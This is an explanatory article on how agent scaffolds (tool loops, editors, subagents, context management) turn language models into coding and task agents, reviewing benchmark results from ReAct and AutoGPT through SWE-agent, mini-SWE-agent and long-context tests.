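# What agent scaffolds add to language models, and why autonomous agents have lagged behind chat

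## How a scaffold turns a language model into an agent

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers measure the text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and a model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. In single-turn use, the simplest way of using a model, someone sends a complete request and the model writes one answer. The model cannot open a file that nobody pasted in or run the code it has just written. It also keeps nothing afterwards, so the next request must include any earlier text the model needs. A chat is a series of such requests. The chat application re-sends the conversation each time, and the user tries out the answers and reports back.

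An agent makes many such requests in a row without the person acting in between. The scaffold (also called a "harness" or "wrapper") makes this possible. It is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls, keeps the state of the work and decides when to stop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, working in a closed loop so that each action can depend on the results of earlier ones. By this definition, a script that runs the same five commands whatever happens is not an agent, and neither is a single call to a model.

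How much of an agent's performance comes from the scaffold, and how much from the model? People often ask what agents add "beyond the base model", but researchers also use "base model" for a model that has only been pre-trained and not yet taught to follow instructions. The useful comparison is with the bare model, meaning the finished product called without tools, memory or a loop. The scaffold's contribution is not small. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best and worst scaffolds for the same model were 19.4 percentage points apart on one coding leaderboard. Yet agents have long had a worse reputation than chatbots. Why have the same models done worse when working alone over many steps than when answering one question, and how far is that still true?

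### The agent loop

A run goes like this:

1. The scaffold builds an input. It contains standing instructions, the task, a description of the tools on offer and the record of the run so far.
2. The model replies with some reasoning and a proposed action, such as a command to run, in a format that the scaffold can parse.
3. The scaffold runs the action. The model never touches the computer itself: it writes the text of a command, and ordinary code executes that command or refuses to.
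4. The scaffold adds the action and its result to the record.
5. If no stopping rule applies, the scaffold goes back to step 1.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind much of this design, describes each step formally. At step t, the model uses the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a an action, to produce the next action aₜ. *ReAct* added the option of producing a "thought", a piece of reasoning that changes nothing in the outside world and only lengthens the context for the next step.

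An agent usually stops when the model has an answer and calls an action that means "finished". The model may never call it, so scaffolds also need a limit. Hu and colleagues stopped their agents after 250 steps on two of their three benchmarks, with limits of six hours per task and three minutes per command. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation limits tokens instead. In its scaffold, which Epoch AI calls a "simple loop", the model takes one action, gets the output and a reminder of its remaining budget, and then takes the next. An agent that exceeds the budget must submit its work as it stands. Epoch AI has seen this only in unusual cases, such as an agent stuck repeating itself.

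Those budgets run to millions of tokens because every call re-sends the whole record. If each step adds k tokens, the model has to process about nk tokens on call number n, and k·n(n+1)/2 over the whole run. After a hundred steps of 1,000 tokens each, the final input is 100,000 tokens, but the model has processed about five million in total. Model providers charge less for text that they have already processed and cached, but that text still takes up space in the context window.

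### A bug fix, step by step

Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, once had a small bug that let usernames end in an invisible newline character. Its username checks used a search pattern ending in `$`, which in Python matches at the end of a text but also just before a final newline, whereas `\Z` matches only at the very end. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) prints the fix, which changes two lines. The bug and the fix are real, but the steps described here only illustrate how an agent might get from one to the other.

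1. The scaffold sends the model the bug report, the location of the code, and two tools: one runs commands, the other edits files.
2. The model asks for a search for "UsernameValidator". The scaffold runs it and returns a few file names, among them `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`.
3. The model asks for that file. It contains two validators, one for plain ASCII names and one for Unicode names, both with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`.
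4. The model writes a short script that feeds "alice" plus a newline to both validators. The scaffold runs it, and both accept the name.
5. The model changes `$` to `\Z` in the first validator and runs the script again. The first now rejects the name. The second still accepts it.
6. The model makes the same change in the second validator. Both reject the name, and Django's existing tests still pass.
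7. The model calls the "submit" action, and the scaffold ends the run.

The loop's benefit is clearest in step 5. In single-turn use, a half-finished fix like that one would be the final answer, and the user would have to find what was missing. The bare model would also have had to guess the file and its contents. It might well have guessed right for this bug, though. OpenAI found that Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, could reproduce the fix down to the line numbers when given only the task's identification number, presumably because the answer was in its training data.

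### The parts of a scaffold

Epoch AI's loop has little more than tools, a budget reminder and a hard stop. Larger scaffolds add other components. Hu and colleagues built minimal versions of several common ones, which makes them easy to describe.

Tools are the actions that the model can request, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web. Context management controls what stays in the context window. Hu and colleagues' scaffold, for example, saves an oversized output to disk and leaves only its path and a short preview in the input. Memory is information that the scaffold stores outside the window, in files or a database, and retrieves when needed. Planning prompts get the model to write down its steps and keep the list current. Hu and colleagues' scaffold limits this list to ten items, with no more than one in progress, and reminds the model to update it after several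 rounds without a change. Checks use a test suite, a proof checker or another model call to look for faults before the work counts as done. Subagents are separate loops that start with a clean context, do one piece of the task with a restricted set of tools, and return a report to the main agent.

There is no standard list of a scaffold's parts. Guo and colleagues list six, and Hu and colleagues list twelve. The boundaries between parts are somewhat arbitrary. For example, a file of notes is memory, but the model reads and writes it through tools.

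### ReAct and AutoGPT

Before ReAct, most researchers had studied reasoning and acting separately. Chain-of-thought prompting had a model reason in writing before it answered, with no access to the outside world. Other systems had models choose actions without writing out any reasoning. Yao and colleagues had the model alternate between written reasoning and actions. They ran their main experiments on Google's PaLM-540B, with no extra training and only one to six worked examples in the prompt.

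The paper became famous, but its results were mixed. ReAct beat systems that other researchers had trained on thousands of examples. Its lead was 34 percentage points in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and 10 points in WebShop, a simulated online shop. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on more than one Wikipedia article, ReAct got 27.4% right, while the same model reasoning from memory without tools got 29.4%. Part of the reason may be that Yao and colleagues deliberately limited the search tool to returning the first five sentences of a page.

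In samples of failures read by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors rose from 16% to 47%. These included a pattern peculiar to ReAct, in which the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, so this problem has existed since the loop was introduced.

A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), argues that the gains in tasks such as ALFWorld came from worked examples that closely resembled the test problems, not from alternating thoughts with actions. Even swapping in synonyms could disrupt performance. This is a serious objection to the claim that written thoughts make a model plan better. It is a much weaker objection to having the model act and then read what happened, which is the part of the design that every later scaffold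 shares.

AutoGPT drew far more public attention than the ReAct paper. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small video game company, published it on March 30, 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user typed in a goal, and AutoGPT was supposed to break it into tasks and carry them out. At about the same time, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capital investor in Seattle, made a simpler program called BabyAGI after wondering whether GPT-4 could run an entire company. Fortune (2023) described Silicon Valley as buzzing, with people posting videos of agents that looked for sales leads or researched products. AutoGPT soon had more stars on the code-sharing site GitHub than Python.

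Chen, who examined the agents for the venture capital firm Sequoia in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, found little in their code beyond a modified ReAct loop, a list of commands, some storage, and a second call that asked GPT-4 to criticise the action it had just proposed. The agents often performed poorly. One agent, planning a birthday party for a girl who liked unicorns, tried to open a nonexistent file called `daughter_preferences.txt`. Others tried to fetch a tweet, got an "unauthorized" error, and did not work out that logging in might help. Chen compared them to new consultants who are good at describing a plan but very poor at executing it.

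Other accounts from the time describe similar problems. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* describes agents that kept repeating the same task because they got so little outside feedback. *On AutoGPT*, an essay on the craze, reports users' complaints that the program lost focus, and calls the looping "easy enough to fix", which proved optimistic. By Chen's account, the scaffold sent the goal with every call. The history, however, was lost once it outgrew the token limit, and a model with no record of a search may well propose it again. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also blamed the finite context window. At GPT-4's price of three cents per thousand input tokens, a step that filled the model's 8,000-token window cost about 24 cents, and an unattended agent that got stuck could keep adding that charge with each step.

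The first careful measurement came that November in *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a set of 466 questions that are simple but tedious for people, such as finding one enrolment figure on a government website. Mialon and colleagues sorted the questions into three levels of difficulty and gave them to GPT-4 alone, GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools for tasks such as browsing and calculation), and AutoGPT running GPT-4. People got 92% right and GPT-4 with plugins 15%. AutoGPT's results were disappointing compared with those of GPT-4 alone on the middle level and even on the easiest. Mialon and colleagues, one of whom worked at AutoGPT, thought the way it called GPT-4 might be at fault, so this is weak evidence against autonomous agents in general. Plugins did help GPT-4, but a person had picked them to suit each question.

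### The benchmarks

GAIA is still in use, and the best agents in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) scored about 65% on its public questions. Much of the remaining evidence on scaffolds comes from three other benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects, including the Django bug (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The agent edits the code, and hidden tests then check that the issue is fixed and nothing else has broken. SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 harder tasks from 41 code repositories, with reference solutions that average 107 lines across four files (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). Terminal-Bench sets tasks at a computer's command line, such as compiling code or configuring a system. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page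 lists each score under both the model and its agent software, because the software can make a large difference.

Both SWE-bench sets have serious faults. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, found 59.4% of them defective, and found signs that every leading model it tested had seen some of the answers in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken. Absolute scores on either set therefore deserve some suspicion. Comparisons between two scaffolds around the same model are more reliable, since a test that rejects correct fixes penalises both. Leaked answers are a bigger problem for these comparisons, because a model that has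 memorised the fix hardly needs a scaffold to find it, so the scaffold will look less useful than it is.

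## Tools and the design of the interface

A model can only request a tool that its input describes. For each tool, the scaffold supplies a name, a short explanation and a list of parameters. A tool for reading files might have the name `read_file`, a sentence on what it does, and three parameters: a path, a starting line and a number of lines. To use it, the model writes something like this:

```
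{"tool": "read_file", "path": "django/contrib/auth/validators.py", "start": 1, "lines": 40}
```

The scaffold then carries out the call like any other action in the loop, unless the model gets the format wrong. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, describe a scaffold as sorting each reply into a final answer, a tool call or a malformed string. Scaffolds differ in how they handle malformed replies. SWE-agent, a coding agent from 2024, returns an error message and asks again until it gets a valid reply. It then removes all but the first error message from the record.

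Scaffolds commonly give a model its tool descriptions in one of two ways. A scaffold can write the descriptions into the standing instructions, ask for calls in an agreed format, and search the model's reply for those calls. Or it can use native tool calling, which sends the descriptions separately to the model provider as JSON schemas, machine-readable lists of fields and their types. According to *Cline v3.35* (Baumann, 2025), the coding agent Cline switched to native tool calling in October 2025. The choice can affect results. The SWE-bench team warns that scores from versions 1 and 2 of its standard scaffold are not necessarily comparable, because version 1 picks commands out of the model's text and version 2 uses tool calling.

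### New actions and more reliable actions

Tools can help in two ways. Some let the model do things it otherwise could not, such as running code or searching a codebase that nobody has pasted in. Others give it a better way to do what it could already do. For instance, a model with a command line can in principle already change any file, so an editing tool helps only if the model makes fewer mistakes with it.

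*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) measured both gains on one model, GPT-4 Turbo. The tests used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug-fixing tasks from the original SWE-bench. In the simplest setup, a keyword search picked out some relevant files and the model wrote a fix in one go. In the second, the model worked in a loop with a Linux shell, the standard text interface for giving a computer commands. In the third, it also had SWE-agent's purpose-built commands.

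| Setup with GPT-4 Turbo | Tasks solved | Average cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved files, one answer | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Loop with a shell | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| Loop with SWE-agent's interface | 18.00% | $1.67 |

Moving from a single answer to a shell added about 8 points. Not all of that came from the new actions, since the model also made many more calls and cost eleven times as much. The gain from adding new commands to the shell is easier to interpret. They added 7 more points for an extra 21 cents, and a sufficiently skilled user could have done everything they did from the shell.

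Yang and colleagues also give a larger figure for the interface's effect, 10.7 points, but it comes from comparing a SWE-agent prompt that included a worked example with a shell prompt that didn't. The gap is 7 points when both prompts include an example and 9 when neither does.

### What SWE-agent changed

Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent with first showing empirically that the interface matters when the model stays the same. Its developers, Yang and colleagues, argued that programs built for people may not suit a language model. A model has to process every word on a screen, including clutter a person would ignore, and irrelevant text can make its answers worse. So they read through GPT-4 Turbo's runs, looked for where it struggled, and changed the commands. They came to favour simple commands that each accomplish a lot, short but informative feedback, and guardrails that catch mistakes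 early.

The editor made the largest difference. With only a shell, the model had to rewrite whole files or use `sed`, a text-substitution command that is awkward for multi-line changes. Neither method displays the result. SWE-agent's `edit` command replaces a range of lines and shows the new version. When Yang and colleagues removed it, the score fell from 18.0% to 10.3%.

The `edit` command also runs a linter, a program that checks code for errors, and discards any edit that would introduce a serious one. Without the linter, the score was 15.0%. The model would, for example, break the indentation and then edit the same lines repeatedly. Just over half of the runs on the full benchmark contained at least one failed edit. An attempted edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failure.

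Even the number of lines shown in the file viewer affected SWE-agent's score. The viewer shows 100 lines at a time. Showing 30 lowered the score to 14.3%, and showing the whole file lowered it to 12.7%.

One percentage point on this test is three tasks, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues also designed the commands around GPT-4 Turbo, but the commands worked with another model too. Claude 3 Opus solved 13.0% of the tasks with SWE-agent and 4.3% with retrieval alone.

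### Tools that make an agent worse

Yang and colleagues tested a search command modelled on the search box in a code editor, and GPT-4 Turbo solved fewer tasks with it (12.0%) than with no special search command (15.7%). The command showed one match at a time and had a "next" button. People skip through such results and stop when they have seen enough, but GPT-4 Turbo tended to call "next" until it had looked at every match, which used up its budget or its context window. The version that worked lists all the matches together, and if there are more than 50 it shows none of them and suggests a narrower query. Both versions search the same files but differ in how much text they return and how many steps it takes to get it.

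A large set of tools has drawbacks even when each tool works. The descriptions take up space in the context window, and overlapping tools make the model more likely to pick the wrong one. Poor descriptions lead to calls with the wrong arguments, and every failed call uses another step. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from the software company Vercel, which cut an agent from 15 tools to 2 and saw its success rate rise from 80% to 100%. Their table does not list the number of tasks, so the rise could be one more success out of five. SWE-agent's search command is better evidence that a plausible tool can do harm.

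### Agentless and the fixed pipeline

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) appeared two months after SWE-agent and built a system on the idea that if models handle tools badly, perhaps they should not choose their own actions. Its scaffold always goes through the same three stages: find the place to edit, write the fix and test it.

To find where to edit, the scaffold shows the model a tree of file names and has it pick the files likely to contain the bug. A text-similarity search adds a few more. The scaffold then shows an outline of those files, mostly class and function headings, and has the model pick the relevant parts. It shows the code of those parts, and the model chooses where to edit. The model then writes 40 candidate fixes and up to 40 versions of a test meant to reproduce the bug. The scaffold runs the tests, keeps the fixes that break the fewest existing tests, prefers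 those that pass the new test, and submits the most common remaining fix.

With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, or 32%, at $0.70 each. SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 23% at $1.62 each. No open-source system did better than Agentless, but AutoCodeRover-v2, the best open agent with the same model, solved only four fewer tasks. The best commercial system solved 43%, and one that also used GPT-4o solved 38%.

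Xia and colleagues argued that the models of the time were easily confused when they had many possible actions, and that one wrong step could spoil the next thirty. That was a reasonable diagnosis in 2024, and the results fit it. But Agentless differs from SWE-agent in more than its fixed order of steps, since it also selects from 40 candidate fixes. It still runs code and searches the repository, so it keeps most of the new actions that an agent has and removes only the model's choice among them.

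*PatchPilot* (2025), which describes a later bug-fixing system, points out that Agentless's fixed order prevents it from going back to revise its diagnosis when every candidate fix fails. Agentless's tests were also unreliable. For 213 of the 300 tasks, it produced a test that seemed to reproduce the bug, but only 94 of these tests accepted the correct fix. Some systems combine a fixed order with choices by the model. RepairAgent, as *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes it, lets the model choose its actions but offers different tools at different stages.

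Fixed pipelines remained in use after models improved. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, uses a simplified version of Agentless for its coding tests. One advantage is that developers can focus training on a single skill, writing the fix, because the scaffold determines the order of the steps.

### mini-SWE-agent

The group behind SWE-agent dropped most of its own interface in mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of Python. It has no special search command, file viewer or editor, only bash, the usual Linux shell. Every command runs in a fresh process, and the scaffold adds each command and its output to the record. In the version of the code that SWE-bench (2025) published, the run ends when a command prints an agreed phrase as its first line of output.

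On PyPI's *Mini SWE Agent* page, the developers explain that they heavily emphasized special interfaces in 2024, but that more capable models no longer needed much of this. They now recommend the small version as the default. It has also become a standard way to compare models. For example, Epoch AI notes that every current result on DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, comes from mini-SWE-agent.

Its scores are hard to argue with. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page (2026) has Claude Opus 5 at 97% with mini-SWE-agent, for $1.29 a task. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has stopped running the benchmark on new releases because so little room is left. The page also lists two models with both mini-SWE-agent and more elaborate commercial scaffolds:

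| Model | Scaffold | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 |

The simplest scaffold scored highest for both models but was also the most expensive, so the commercial scaffolds may have scored lower because they did less work, rather than because their tools hindered the models. Leaked answers may also make better tools look less useful than they are.

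Tools still matter. A shell is one tool, but it lets a model search, edit, run programs and write new tools for itself. mini-SWE-agent shows that good models can now fix ordinary bugs without a special interface on top of the shell. Hu and colleagues likewise found that richer scaffolds add less on this kind of task as models improve.

### Adding one component at a time

ProgramBench tasks require an agent to write a whole program, whereas fixing a bug usually means changing a few functions. The agent can run a reference copy of an existing program to see how it behaves, and must then write its own version from scratch, often tens of thousands of lines long. Hu and colleagues used all 200 tasks to find out which parts of a scaffold are worth having. They added minimal versions of five components to mini-SWE-agent, one at a time, and called the result NanoHarness. They ran each with two Chinese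 models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without extended reasoning and with a limit of 300 steps.

Skills are instruction files, on subjects such as diagnosing a failed build, that the model can load as needed. Compaction shortens the earlier part of a run to fit the context window. Hu and colleagues tested two sets of subagents, one general and one specific to the task, so the five components make six additions.

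| Added to mini-SWE-agent | Score, Qwen | Score, DeepSeek | Input tokens, Qwen | Input tokens, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.57 | +3.54 | +8% | +19% |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 | +7% | −10% |
| Planning list | small gain | small gain | +21% | +4% |
| Skills | gain | larger gain | +13% | +3% |
| Compaction | −4.86 | −3.85 | −54% | −77% |
| General subagents | loss | loss | +10% | +52% |
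| All components | +7.37 | +6.21 | +16% | +7% |

The score changes are in percentage points, from starting scores of 42.88 for Qwen and 45.14 for DeepSeek.

A recent comparison of agents with and without the file tools addresses the same question that SWE-agent raised. The four tools read part of a file, write a file, make a local edit and find files by name. Bash can already do all of this, so these tools add reliability rather than new abilities. Adding them still raised the scores of strong 2026 models by about four points, although some of that gain may come from native tool calling, which was part of the same component.

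More surprisingly, only the task-specific set of subagents helped, although both sets led to far more tool calls. The general set divides the work by the usual stages of software development, such as analysing requirements, designing the architecture and writing tests. The task-specific set has one subagent that studies how the original program behaves, one that compares the outputs of the original and the copy on the same inputs, and one that reviews the work before submission. These roles suit ProgramBench particularly well, so part of the gain comes from people who understood the benchmark and built that understanding into the scaffold. That part may not transfer to other tasks.

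Agents with compaction used far less text, but their scores fell by several points. Hu and colleagues think compaction removed requirements and debugging details that the model needed later. The runs also shortened from 104 steps to 62 for Qwen and from 142 to 54 for DeepSeek, so the agents may simply have stopped too early.

All the components together beat any single one, but their gains are not additive. For Qwen, file tools and task-specific subagents gained a total of 10.48 points when tested separately, while the full version gained 7.37. The full version also includes compaction, and Hu and colleagues did not report a version with only the helpful components, which might have scored higher. Even so, NanoHarness scored within about two points of Claude Code on both models, and its few simple components were enough to achieve roughly four-fifths of Claude Code's lead over mini-SWE-agent.

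A scaffold can raise a model's score even when the model can already run any command. One reason may be that agents often misjudge how much to explore, as Hu and colleagues found when they read failed runs. Some agents tested one small detail of the original program after another, missed its main functions, and ran short of budget. Others looked at a few examples, assumed they understood the program, and checked their own version with only a few quick tests.

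One task was to rebuild jq, a command-line program for processing JSON data. With mini-SWE-agent, the agent ran the original 133 times, and its copy passed 1,602 of 6,491 tests, or 25%. With NanoHarness, it ran the original only 43 times, and its copy passed 4,425, or 68%. On calcurse, a text-based calendar, the agent with mini-SWE-agent ran the original too few times rather than too many. It tried the program just 3 times before it started writing, and its copy passed 62% of the tests. With NanoHarness, it tried the original 45 times and its copy passed 75%. Hu and colleagues chose these two cases as illustrations, so the size of the improvements is not typical. Across the Qwen runs, though, both the task-specific subagents and the full NanoHarness reduced the number of runs in which the agent probed the original very little or very heavily.

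## Long context windows

An agent's context window fills up because a simple scaffold keeps almost everything. A coding agent's record soon contains whole files, broad search results, failed commands and long test logs. Every call re-sends this record, so a run of 100 steps that each add 3,000 tokens ends with an input of 300,000 tokens. Over the whole run, the model processes about 15 million input tokens.

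Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's input price as $8 per million tokens, so the reading alone would cost about $121. Cached text costs $0.20 per million tokens, which brings the total down to about $5.40, excluding the model's output and any fee for storing text in the cache. At the prices in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the same run would cost about $8.30. But caching works only while the beginning of the input stays exactly the same, so if a scaffold edits an old part of the record, the developer pays full price again for everything after the edit.

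Agents sometimes fill the window with repeated failed calls. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), a small model running on a local computer tried to list a directory whose path contained a space, and the shell command failed. The model made 274 such calls, 273 of them identical. Each call added 113 tokens, and the run stopped when the input had grown from 1,844 tokens to 32,767. In a scaffold with a dedicated tool for directories, the same model scored 0.786 on the same task.

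### What a longer window adds

The most basic benefit of a long window is that the agent doesn't run out of room. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) ran an open model, Qwen3.6, on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with three window sizes. In the plain version of the scaffold, the model saw the full record of the run at every step, and the run ended when the record no longer fitted in the window. The model solved 43 tasks with a window of 20,480 tokens, 76 with 43,008 and 102 with 262,144. This is a big difference given that the model's weights didn't change, but Lewis ran the three sets at different times, so the window may not explain all of it.

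Context windows have grown about 130-fold since AutoGPT's release, when GPT-4 could read 8,000 tokens. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can read 1,050,000 tokens, or nearly 800,000 words, according to *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*. In 2025, *Gemini 2.5* described models that could already take in all of *Moby-Dick* or a whole codebase at once. An agent that can read the whole codebase at once has less need to guess which files matter.

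A long window also lets a model learn from many examples in the prompt. In 2024 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues found that models often did much better with hundreds or thousands of worked examples than with a handful, a method they called many-shot learning. It requires no retraining, but the model has to process the examples on every call.

Training a model to read longer inputs may reduce its performance. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared long-context and short-context versions of models from two open model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3. The long-context versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons.

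### Finding one fact and combining many

In the best-known test of a long context window, a model must find one sentence, the "needle", hidden in a long, irrelevant text. Strong models now do this very well, but the test is easier than an agent's work in several ways.

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models made better use of a fact near the beginning or end of the input than of one in the middle. *General Decision Models* (2026) still found this U-shaped pattern in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, on inputs of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

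The wording matters too, because a model can find the needle by matching words it shares with the question. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, removes most of that overlap. For example, the text may mention that someone lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question may ask who has been to Dresden. RULER, from 2024, made the task harder in other ways, such as hiding several needles. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) summarises the results of both as showing that models can use much less text effectively than their advertised windows suggest. In 2025 Chroma, a company that makes databases for AI applications, popularised the name "context rot" for the way answers get worse as inputs get longer, even on simple tasks.

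Du and colleagues found in 2025 that longer inputs could lower a model's performance even when it retrieved the relevant evidence perfectly, so better search alone may not cure context rot. The effect isn't universal. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) used the same method on a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, putting up to 63,000 tokens of unrelated prose before arithmetic problems. The failure rate stayed within four percentage points. That prose contained no digits, which probably made it easy to ignore. An agent's record is full of material that is hard to ignore, such as old versions of the file it is editing.

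The most informative recent test separates finding a fact from working something out from the whole input. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, distinguish three abilities:

- Recall means finding an answer that is somewhere in the text.
- State tracking means applying a long series of changes and reporting the result, such as the current contents of a file after many edits.
- Pattern learning means inferring a tendency from many observations, such as predicting a chess player's next move from their past games.

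In one of the state-tracking tasks, there are 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls. The input is a long list of swaps, and the model has to report where the balls on one table ended up. A person with pen and paper could do this reliably, because they would only need to keep track of the current positions. Yen and colleagues gave the task to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and three other commercial models with 512,000 tokens of input. These models had almost perfect recall at that length, but on this task and two similar ones they often did no better than a naive guess.

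Pattern learning also got worse at long lengths, even though more observations should make it easier. Some models improved with a moderate number of observations and then declined. In many-shot learning, past some point, a model may therefore lose more from the length of the prompt than it gains from the extra examples.

Yen and colleagues told the models not to write code for the state-tracking tasks, though a few lines of Python would track the cups perfectly. The result therefore shows what a model can do by reading, and an agent with a shell can avoid some of the problem. Letting the models reason for longer was not enough. Some open models worked through the swaps one by one until they ran out of tokens, and the scores of several open reasoning models stopped rising beyond a limit of about 16,000 thinking tokens.

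How well models handle long inputs also depends on the difficulty of the task. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. The models did well on several of the easier tasks, but their scores dropped sharply as the questions got harder.

The evidence on agents is older and less encouraging. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews a 2025 study in which web agents succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks. When the same tasks came inside a longer history of interactions, success could fall below 10%, even though the information the agents needed was still in the context window. Most of the failing agents lost track of the goal or got stuck in loops. Length may not be the only cause, because a long history also contains the agent's own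 mistakes, which models tend to repeat.

### Scores near a million tokens

Progress on recall has been fast. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beats OpenAI's o3 model* reported that in mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 did well on a test of story comprehension up to 128,000 tokens but dropped off sharply at 192,000, just short of its maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score at more than twice that length on MRCR, a harder kind of needle test. In MRCR, the model reads a long conversation containing several nearly identical requests, such as eight for a poem about tapirs, and has to reproduce the answer to a particular one.

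Anthropic has used a test called GraphWalks, which comes closer to measuring whether a model can combine facts. The input is a long list of connections between points, and in the harder version the model has to find every point a given number of steps from a starting point. Agentpedia, a website about AI agents, lists scores for two Claude models, taken from Anthropic's own report.

| Test | Model | Shorter input | Longer input |
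|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight needles | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256K–512K) | 73.8% (512K–1M) |
| MRCR, eight needles | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256K–512K) | 96.3% (512K–1M) |
| GraphWalks, harder version | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256K) | 68.1 (1M) |
| GraphWalks, harder version | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 (1M) |

Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, suggested that OpenAI may have "vanquished" one of the lasting problems with long contexts. That looks about right for recall, but it would be premature for state tracking, because GPT-5.6 Sol also had near-perfect recall in the tests by Yen and colleagues and still lost track of the cups. They did not test GPT-6 Astra, which may well do better. The GraphWalks scores show models improving at combining facts, but the scores drop clearly between 256,000 tokens and a million.

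Not every current model is this good. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's budget model Luna scores 41.3% on MRCR, compared with 91.5% for Sol. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) reports 84.9% at 128,000 tokens and 26.3% at a million, possibly on a different version of the test. A developer who picks a cheap model for its million-token window may get little use out of most of it.

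### Clearing old tool results

Tool results are the obvious thing to cut. An agent that read a 700-line file forty steps ago and has since edited it rarely needs the original text, and it can usually read the file again. The scaffold in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) replaces an old result with a short note giving its line and character counts. In some versions, the note also includes a number that the model can pass to a recall tool to retrieve the full text.

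Lewis tested a gentler rule in a controlled experiment. The plain version of the scaffold, called Yuj, kept the full record in the model's input. The modified version began shortening old tool results once the input reached half the context window. It left the four newest results whole and replaced the middle of older ones with a marker. The maximum length halved each time a result's age doubled. In one run, the rule cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512 in the model's input, while the scaffold kept the full text elsewhere. The rule is mechanical and needs no extra call to a model.

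If the model repeated a failing command, or kept rereading the same material without making an edit, the modified scaffold also reminded it to try something else. A few other safeguards handled predictable command problems, such as oversized setup output. Both versions used the same model, tasks and window size.

| Context window | Solved with full record | Solved with modified version |
|---|---|---|
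| 20,480 tokens | 43 of 169 | 72 of 169 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 of 169 | 87 of 169 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 of 169 | 101 of 169 |

With the smallest window, the modified version recovered about half of the tasks the model lost when its window was cut from the largest size. Three other open models also solved more tasks with the modified version at the smallest size: Devstral went from 22 to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54, and Nemotron from 16 to 25, though Nemotron's gain could be due to chance. On 316 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, with a 49,152-token window, Qwen3.6 went from 31 solved to 72.

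The modified version seems to have helped mostly because it let the agent keep working. With the smallest window, it took about twice as many steps as the plain version (6,517 against 3,280) and read more than twice as many tokens, because the plain version so often hit the limit and stopped. With the largest window, where almost no run hit the limit, the advantage on both SWE-bench sets disappeared. This is only weak evidence against context rot, because at that size the modified version cut the average input per step by only about 7%. On FeatureBench, another set of coding tasks, the modified version still passed more of the required tests with the largest window (30.7% against 23.9%), but it completed no more tasks.

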